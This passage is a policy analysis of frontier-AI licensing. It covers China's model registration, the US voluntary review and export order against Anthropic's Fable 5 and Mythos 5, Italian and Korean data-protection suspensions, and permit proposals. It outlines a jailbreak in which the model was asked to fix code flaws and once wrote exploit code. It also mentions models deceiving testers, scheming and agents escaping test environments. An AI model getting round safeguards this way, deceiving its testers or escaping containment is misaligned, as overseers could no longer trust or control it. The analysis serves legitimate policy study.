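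In practice, the developer applies to the regulator's provincial office, which tests the model and passes the file to the national office. The service can open to the public once registered. Officials can therefore stop a launch by doing nothing, and the developer must convince them that the model is acceptable, so lawyers and researchers often call the system licensing.

The Chinese search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but limited it to invited users. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, when several rivals also opened theirs after the regulator had cleared a first batch of services. Part of that wait was for the rules themselves, which were still a draft in the spring. In 2024 an employee of a Chinese AI company told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process had taken months. Advisers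 who handle applications commonly quote three to six months.

The regulator counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. Apps that only use a model someone else has registered go through a lighter procedure, and hundreds have done so.

The tests mostly concern what a model says. A technical standard first issued in 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit is worth copying even by governments that reject the 95% requirement, because it makes the regulator check for excessive caution as well as danger.

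China's system is a poor model for American law, because American courts would almost certainly strike down a permit of this kind as a prior restraint. But it suggests that an agency can process hundreds of AI services under a permit regime, at least when the tests are standardised and check whether the services' answers are acceptable. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, or would deceive its testers, requires different skills and probably takes much longer.

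The regime also has a large gap because it covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. It does not cover a developer's internal use of a model, or, apparently, the publication of a model's weights if the developer offers no service with them.

Registration has not kept Chinese developers from competing. In July 2026 the start-up Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive American systems, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. We can't tell from this how much registration has held Chinese developers back, since nobody knows how well they would have done without it. But a rule that delays services offered to the public without restricting research seems compatible with rapid progress.

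### Voluntary review in the United States

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", which are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get a model early. The 30 days therefore run up to the planned release to these partners, rather than to the public release as Burg and Worcester's account suggested, and the public might have to wait longer. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

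The review applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens wouldn't qualify. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, points out that the benchmarks may never be public, so developers would have to ask the government whether a model is covered.

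Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On paper, the order therefore sets no default and requires neither side to prove anything.

On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and its chief executive called it "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. Eastland and Cook report that OpenAI also made significant changes to the model before release, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic objected to the government's demands as excessive.

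The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. The center is not neutral, but its main evidence is OpenAI's own announcement. The government's silence kept GPT-5.6 off the general market for those 12 days, as a permit law would have done.

One case doesn't establish a system, however, and OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. Companies selling shares also wait for clearance, but they know the rules and can rely on a 20-day default that AI developers don't have. The administration finalised a framework for the reviews in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models developers have submitted, how long each review took or what the government asked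 for.

Developers can also end a voluntary review whenever they want. Britain's AISI has no legal right to test models, and in September *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

### An American testing body with a small budget

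Much of the government's civilian expertise in testing AI is in a small centre within the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until this autumn, when the administration renamed it CAISSI because it prefers the term "super intelligence". The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI gets. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) puts it at $15 million, which he considers too little to assess models systematically. He wants Congress to provide at least $100 million.

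Either figure is tiny compared with the $680 million the FDA spent on drug reviews in 2008. A frontier AI regulator would examine far fewer products, but it would have to compete with AI companies for staff and pay for a lot of computing.

The centre has difficulties besides money. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to a White House office. Some people think this will give the centre more influence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

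The centre still produces some tests with outside help. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions are secret, so developers can't train their models to pass. DualChem was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre, which was announced about 20 months earlier, in February 2025.

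The centre could not run either regime well now. Sexton's $100 million would make either one more credible, and would probably do more for safety than which one is chosen.

### A regulator modelled on Wall Street's

In July, Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokers fund and that supervises them under SEC oversight. AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set the safety standards. The president had not yet reviewed the plan, and the reporters' sources said it might change.

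The comparison with FINRA leaves open which regime the new body would run. FINRA mostly makes rules and punishes brokers who break them, but in many public offerings it must also approve the banks' fees before anyone can sell the shares. An AI body modeled on FINRA could require approval before release, or it could let companies decide when to release models and only inspect and discipline them.

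By September the administration was emphasising self-policing instead. On 29 September, the president and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the controls work, and to accept outside audits. The accord is voluntary and doesn't make the release of any model depend on the government's view of it.

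CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines that came later. Each company should form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. A committee of each company's board will aim to meet by the January date to review compliance. The administration hasn't said how it will check that companies take these steps, according to the Associated Press.

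The accord could still have some effect through the courts. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that commitments like these can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. Someone suing for negligence could point out that the developer had skipped an audit its competitors considered normal.

Incident reporting may become mandatory. Jay Clayton, who heads the president's new task force on AI, told an interviewer in October that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He also said he didn't want to hold developers back, so his recommendations, due around 1 February, are unlikely to include a permit requirement.

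### State laws without a power to block

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model before or when releasing it. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

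The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 gives no official the power to forbid or suspend a release. A developer could publish an honest report describing a dangerous model, follow its own framework and then release the model without breaching any of these duties. The FRONTIER Act copies much of this design and adds the emergency order that California left out.

New York came closer to controlling release. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged the risk and the state could have sued afterwards, so this was still not a permit. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.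 Neither New York nor California has an office that approves models before release, and nor does Illinois, whose SB 315 deals with frontier AI.

More state laws may follow. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

### What a few months of enforcement can reveal

The absence of a recall in Europe is almost no evidence about safety, since even two decades without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that a regime works. The Commission may also be settling its concerns through letters and meetings, or it may not yet have the staff to evaluate a model.

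Delay is easier to measure, because researchers could record when the same model becomes available in the United States, the EU and China, and see whether the gaps grow as enforcement begins. They would have to allow for privacy and competition law, which have also delayed launches in Europe, and collect the dates themselves. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined in September to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

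China, with three years of practice and hundreds of decisions, should be the best source of evidence if its regulator published more about them. The regulator's public list gives each service's name and registration date but omits application dates and refusals, which outsiders would need to calculate the typical wait and the refusal rate.

The incidents of summer 2026 are more informative than any of these counts. They happened during testing, so neither a release permit nor a waiting period would have prevented them. This became clear within only a few months because the problem was what the rules covered rather than how well officials applied them.

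American states are adopting AI laws in different years, as they once did securities laws, but a comparison between states like Agrawal's would reveal little about the laws' effects. Developers offer the same model in California and Texas, so any safety improvement from SB 53 would reach both states.

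## Cases in which a government stopped an AI product

Governments have already stopped AI products under older laws on exports and personal data, without using an AI law. In the most drastic case, the United States suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026. Data protection authorities had earlier acted against ChatGPT in Italy and against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea.

### Four days on the market

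Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. It released Fable 5 to the public with added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told government officials about the launch several times beforehand and that they had not objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the government among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before release.

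Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a *jailbreak*, a way to get past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that its chief executive described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

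Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side said that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix or withdraw the model. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model. Anthropic therefore seems to have received an unwritten request before the order, and to have had only hours to respond.

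The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

### A licence requirement for two named models

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to block chip sales to China, but never one this broad. The letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required Anthropic "until further notice" to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the models, or face civil and criminal penalties.

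Commerce had in effect imposed a permit regime on two models that were already on the market. Anthropic had been able to release them on 9 June because the government did not object. After 12 June, Anthropic could not have offered them to any foreign user unless the government approved a licence.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, but not citizens or lawful permanent residents. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone. Its other models stayed available.

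In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't explain in the letter which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

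In public, officials talked mostly about the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that they also worried China could copy the model by training another on its answers. But American criminals could have used the jailbreak as easily as foreign spies, and the letter let Anthropic keep serving American users. Export law allows the Commerce Department to keep technology from foreigners but not to declare a product unsafe.

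Lawyers also disagree about whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not its parameters. According to the Harvard essay, Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The rule on releases to foreigners also exempts compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The chance that someone might copy Fable from its answers therefore seems a weak basis for control.

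In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that it covers all use of a model. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered it.

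### What officials knew about the jailbreak

Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and said the flaws were minor and already known. Its statement did not mention that, in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June.

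By then Anthropic had run the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable because of this jailbreak removed almost no danger, since an attacker could have immediately used another model.

These were the developer's own tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the response was "way out of line" with the report's contents and that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders ask. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Many of them presumably hadn't seen the Amazon report.

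A White House official said that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments belonged to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre (S&P Global, 2026). The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic, but mostly because the government supplied so little evidence of its own.

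### Getting the models back

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what standard of evidence Commerce had applied, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, who could restore access, and on what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The order had left most of these questions unanswered.

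The company had few ways to appeal. The U.S. Code exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on hearings and judicial review. A company can generally appeal within the department, but the appeal goes to the official who runs the bureau that made the decision. It can also sue on the grounds that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute, which is harder to win than an ordinary challenge. A customer, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, was the first to sue, asking a federal judge on 23 June to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026).

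Negotiation worked faster. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after Lutnick "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could approve its users one by one. On 30 June, after 18 days, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

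In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also interrupts innocent coding requests more often. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models. Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to its most capable models. Spencer Fane notes that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement without defining when it would, and did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal if it did.

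### An emergency measure or an improvised licence

Defenders of the order can point out that Anthropic itself had said Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, so the public's protection depended on Fable's safeguards. When a trusted partner reported a weakness in those safeguards and the company wouldn't pause access, officials could act that day or wait to see whether someone exploited it. They had no AI statute to act under. The order was quick and reversible, and it left Fable with tighter safeguards. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

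Critics call this a licensing system that Congress never passed. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would now have to go through the administration, although the president's order of 2 June had said it did not create mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order, and said that none had to.

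The critics also suspect that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the defense secretary publicly celebrated the export order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. That suggests the jailbreak was not the only reason for the order, though the agency's concern about who was getting access to Mythos may have been serious.

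The defence is persuasive only if the jailbreak gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, and the published tests suggest it didn't. The procedural criticism stands even if officials were right about the danger, because they gave no one outside the government a way to check. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. A clause in the FRONTIER Act would bar officials from halting models by other routes, such as the one used here.

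Some of the harm fell on American developers in general. Lawfare, a site on national security law, says users abroad lost trust that will be hard to rebuild. It notes that Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised its model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, halted ChatGPT in Italy by ordering OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people there. On 20 March a fault in ChatGPT had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and didn't check users' ages.

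The authority's president issued the order alone, under a rule for urgent cases that requires the full board to confirm the decision afterwards. The order took effect immediately, without a hearing. OpenAI had 20 days to say what it was doing to comply and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. It could challenge the order in court. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy at once.

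The authority could act this fast partly because European data protection law requires companies to be able to show that they comply. Officials could cite the lack of a privacy notice without having to prove that ChatGPT had hurt anyone.

On 11 April, after meeting with the company, the authority set conditions for lifting the order. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to publish a privacy notice, state a lawful basis for training on personal data, let people object to that use or have false information about them corrected or erased, and ask users their age. It had longer to introduce stronger age checks and run a publicity campaign. OpenAI reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it. The authority kept investigating, and in December 2024 it fined the company €15 million. OpenAI said it would appeal.

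None of the conditions changed what the model could do. OpenAI could meet them by writing documents and adding forms, which largely explains why four weeks were enough.

### What the block did to programmers

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the sudden block to measure what people lose when a government takes away an AI tool. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they compared the coding output of professionals in Italy and other European countries, using data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. If output fell only in Italy, the block was the likely cause.

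Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days of the block and then recovered. To see why, they compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed the same trends before the block. Italians searched more for tools that hide a user's location and made more use of Tor, a network that does this, than the comparison predicted. The researchers concluded that programmers quickly learned to get round the block and lost work time while doing so.

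The 50% figure is based on two days, and a later study by the same economists qualified it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) covers more than 36,000 GitHub users. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The later result is more believable because the sample is larger and the study also measured code quality. Since the effects differed by experience, no single figure can describe how the block affected productivity, even among programmers.

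The evidence of evasion has held up better, and it matters more for safety. OpenAI blocked Italy by location, so people there could still get in by appearing to be in France. Anthropic closed Fable worldwide, so faking a location would not have worked. When a country orders a foreign developer to block its residents, attackers will try to get around the block, and it will mostly stop people who don't try very hard.

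### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot app that quickly topped download charts. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority gave the company 20 days to explain what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority called this answer completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

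South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission advised DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app, and the company did so voluntarily from 15 February. DeepSeek also appointed a local representative and conceded that it had partly neglected Korean law. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent personal data abroad without consent, including users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

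Neither authority could stop people from using the model itself. DeepSeek had published R1's parameters on 20 January, so Italians and Koreans could run their own copies or use the model through American hosting companies. This hardly mattered for data protection, because a copy on someone else's server sends nothing to DeepSeek. But if the authorities had been concerned about a dangerous capability, both actions would have come too late.

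### Comparing the four suspensions

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Jailbreak that Amazon reported | Data leak and missing privacy notice | Dismissive reply to questions | Doubts about data handling |
| Notice to the company | Hours | None | Two days after first questions | About two weeks of contact |
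| Proof | Risk asserted, details not given | Gaps visible in OpenAI's own documents | Company's own reply | Company's admission |
| Duration | 18 days | Four weeks | No end date set | Ten weeks, new downloads only |
| Evasion | None for these models, rivals available | Location-hiding tools | Published parameters | Website and published parameters |
| Exit | New classifier and commitments | Notices, user rights, age question | None agreed | New privacy policy, end of some transfers |

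Although the cases are few, they show that a government can shut off a widely used hosted model within a day, and that officials who said nothing before a release may still object after it. The three suspensions that ended did so through negotiation, as most disputes over securities filings and mergers do. In each, the company changed something the regulator had asked about.

But we can't tell from four cases how often governments stop AI products wrongly, because we don't see the products that officials examined and left alone. We also can't tell how much harm the suspensions prevented. For example, we don't know whether anyone would have used Amazon's technique for an attack during those 18 days.

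The durations can't be used to predict how long a stop order under an AI law would last, because Anthropic only had to block one known technique. A developer whose model deceived its testers might have no reliable fix.

Nobody has tested enforcement against a developer that refuses to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic obeyed within hours because they had staff, customers and assets within reach of the law. DeepSeek told the Italian authority that the law didn't apply to the company, and the authority could do little more than restrict the service inside Italy.

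## Proposals to require a permit for frontier models

In all four cases, officials acted after people had begun using the product. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and some AI executives have proposed requiring developers to get approval before release.

### From Senate testimony to draft laws

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to take the licence away from a company that broke safety standards. In written answers after the hearing, quoted in *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), he wrote that licensing requirements are "common in safety-critical and other high-risk contexts". A month before the hearing, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had asked another Senate committee for a licensing regime.

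That July, Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for deployment, for development or for both. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would make a licence depend on a developer's risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The regulator could audit applicants. A developer would have to show that it followed good procedures, but the conditions did not require the regulator to find each new model safe.

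Altman later changed his position. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

### A certification process in five stages

Salvador's proposal is the most detailed. He adapts it from type certification, the process by which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs, and puts a hypothetical Federal AI Administration in charge. Each stage ends at a "gate" that the developer can't pass without the agency's approval, so the agency can block a model at any stage by doing nothing.

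1. **Ideation.** The developer discusses its plans informally with the agency and reports how much computing power it intends to use. Only models above 10²⁶ operations normally go further, though the agency can include a smaller model with an unusual design.
2. **Before training.** The developer applies for permission to train. A board of agency officials and independent experts examines the application.
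3. **Training.** The agency monitors the work and lists the requirements that the model must meet before release. The developer plans an experiment to demonstrate each one.
4. **Compliance.** The developer runs the experiments and the agency verifies them. If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a deployment card setting out how the developer may release it.
5. **After deployment.** The developer keeps up the required safety and security measures, and the agency can order a recall.

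In the application to train, the developer has to describe the model, its training data, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centre. The developer also has to predict what the model will be able to do at several *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. These predictions can be based on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it.

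If a developer predicts that its model will solve 30–40% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training, and the checkpoint solves 55%, the agency may pause the training or examine it more closely, because it approved security for a weaker model. A developer that overestimates its model's abilities has to pay for precautions it doesn't need. Salvador expects these two consequences to make developers predict as accurately as they can. He recommends checkpoint predictions for any kind of AI regulation, and a notify-and-halt law could require them in a notice filed before training.

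Salvador wants control to begin before training because thieves could steal a model before its release. He accepts that a government could start by requiring approval before release and add approval before training later. The test-environment escapes of summer 2026 make approval before training seem more urgent. A board that had asked OpenAI how it would contain its agents might have found the weakness that OpenAI's own staff missed.

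His main evidence that certification works is the FAA's record. Between 2010 and 2024, two people died in American commercial aviation, which has more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people abroad in a type of aircraft the FAA had certified. It also predates the January 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people but was not caused by the aircraft's design. Air traffic control, maintenance and pilot training also keep passengers safe, so certification deserves only part of the credit for the low number of deaths.

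Salvador also argues that a regulator with the power to recall products is "an approval regulator in all but name", because it effectively controls what goes on sale. This is an overstatement, since developers release models without the European Commission's approval even though it can recall them.

### Testing frontier AI against the conditions

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter, who also led the research on FDA deadlines, and Ezell (2024) examine the conditions a system like Salvador's needs to work. They define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a firm may proceed. Each power strengthens the other, because a firm that can't sell without good results has to test in the way the regulator wants. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval regulation is the best approach even for drugs, but they describe the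 conditions that make it possible there and doubt that frontier AI meets all of them.

**A definable product.** The FDA approves a particular molecule, which is the same in every pill, but a developer can change a model's behaviour after approval by training it further, connecting it to new tools or altering its safeguards. Salvador would certify the model itself but not the systems built on it. Under that rule, an agency would have had to treat Claude Fable 5 and the less protected Mythos 5 alike, because both ran on the same model. It would do better to approve a model together with its safeguards and tools, and to require a new application when any of them changed substantially. The law would then have to define a substantial change, which has been difficult with medical devices.

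**Credible trials.** Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so regulators check for liver damage, which they have established ways to measure. Trials also produce enough side effects for statisticians to estimate how common they will be. Carpenter and Ezell see *Knightian uncertainty* in AI, meaning that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the harms. They add that the harm may spread. Volunteers in a drug trial accept a risk to themselves, but the victims of a pathogen made with a model's help would never have agreed to take part.

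Developers can still run trials on narrower questions. Researchers could ask one group of novices to do harmless laboratory tasks with a model's help and another group to do them without it. Comparing the results would measure how much the model helps amateurs, much as a drug trial measures a drug's effect. So AI meets this condition for some known dangers, but nobody has a trial that shows a model is safe in general. Critics of permits consider that a decisive objection. Carpenter and Ezell reply that the FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology and cancer research, and that better evaluations and experience with other AI rules could help standards for AI develop too. An agency could begin by requiring tests for two or three dangers, but it would have to tell the public that approval covered only those.

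**The regulator must be able to judge the results.** The FDA can draw on doctors, statisticians and university hospitals that don't work for the company. It also knows which trials exist, because a company has to register a drug before testing it on people. An AI developer can test a model in an afternoon without anyone outside knowing, and the federal testing centre couldn't yet review every frontier model properly. Frontier AI is further from meeting this condition than any of the others, but this is also the easiest one for Congress to fix, by funding the regulator and requiring developers to register tests.

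A permit system needs a way to stop evasion. Unapproved drugs are hard to sell widely, partly because insurers pay only for listed products. Frontier developers are also easy to find for now, because few companies can afford the largest training runs, and Salvador thinks spending on that scale is hard to hide. But the cost of a given capability falls quickly. He notes that a 7-billion-parameter model released in late 2023 outscored the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters. A fixed computing threshold would therefore miss more models over time, and a much lower one could bring in more developers than the agency could handle.

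Carpenter and Ezell also point out that one company may train a model, another may modify it and a third may run it for customers. If the developer published the model abroad, an American agency might have nobody to deny a permit to. Cloud providers could decline to run unapproved models, much as insurers decline to pay for unapproved drugs, but they couldn't stop people from running small models on their own machines. A permit regime could therefore cover today's largest American developers fairly well but the rest of the market poorly.

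### Four current versions

Recent proposals differ in what they would ask of developers and in how clearly they deal with an agency that fails to decide.

| Proposal | What the developer must show | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | That it has taken part in government testing and supplied what officials asked for | Release is probably lawful |
| White House plan, May 2026 | That the model is "proven safe" | Never settled; blocked if it followed drug law |
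| Third Way, August 2026 | That the model passes an independent review | Not specified |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Whatever a new department's rules require | Blocked |

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a U.S. Senate bill (S. 2938), is milder than their 2023 framework. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The tests would check for loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and scheming, among other dangers. According to LegisTrack, a site that summarises bills, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Publishing a model's weights would count as deployment.

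The bill requires developers to cooperate with testing but not to pass, so a developer that had supplied everything could argue that it had complied even if the department had not started testing. The department might answer that cooperating includes waiting for the tests to finish, so Congress should make the bill's text clear on this. CongressDocket, another summary site, lists the penalty as at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a year of noncompliance would cost $365 million, which the largest developers could afford.

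The White House considered a much stricter rule in May 2026. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, and compared it to the FDA's review of drugs. Castro writes in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then appeared to soften this by saying the goal was to support innovation, not bureaucracy. The order that the president signed on 2 June made review voluntary. The administration never said what proof it would have accepted, and no developer could have met a literal requirement to prove a model safe.

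Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants mandatory vetting before release. Its memo, by Sexton, proposes that an independent evaluator answer the question "Is this model safe to release?" A model that failed could not go on sale. The evaluator could be the Commerce Department's testing centre or a government-licensed private auditor. Companies that defend critical infrastructure would get a model before anyone else. Sexton objects that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked.

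Sexton says he doesn't want to give the government a standing veto, and argues that the export order against Fable shows it already has one. But a rule against releasing models that fail evaluation is a veto, whoever applies it. He wants decisions to block or release a model to have time limits, which suggests that a refusal should lapse unless the evaluator renews it. His memo doesn't specify who has the burden of proof or whether a developer may release a model if the evaluator is late. These choices would determine whether his scheme worked like drug approval or like a long waiting period.

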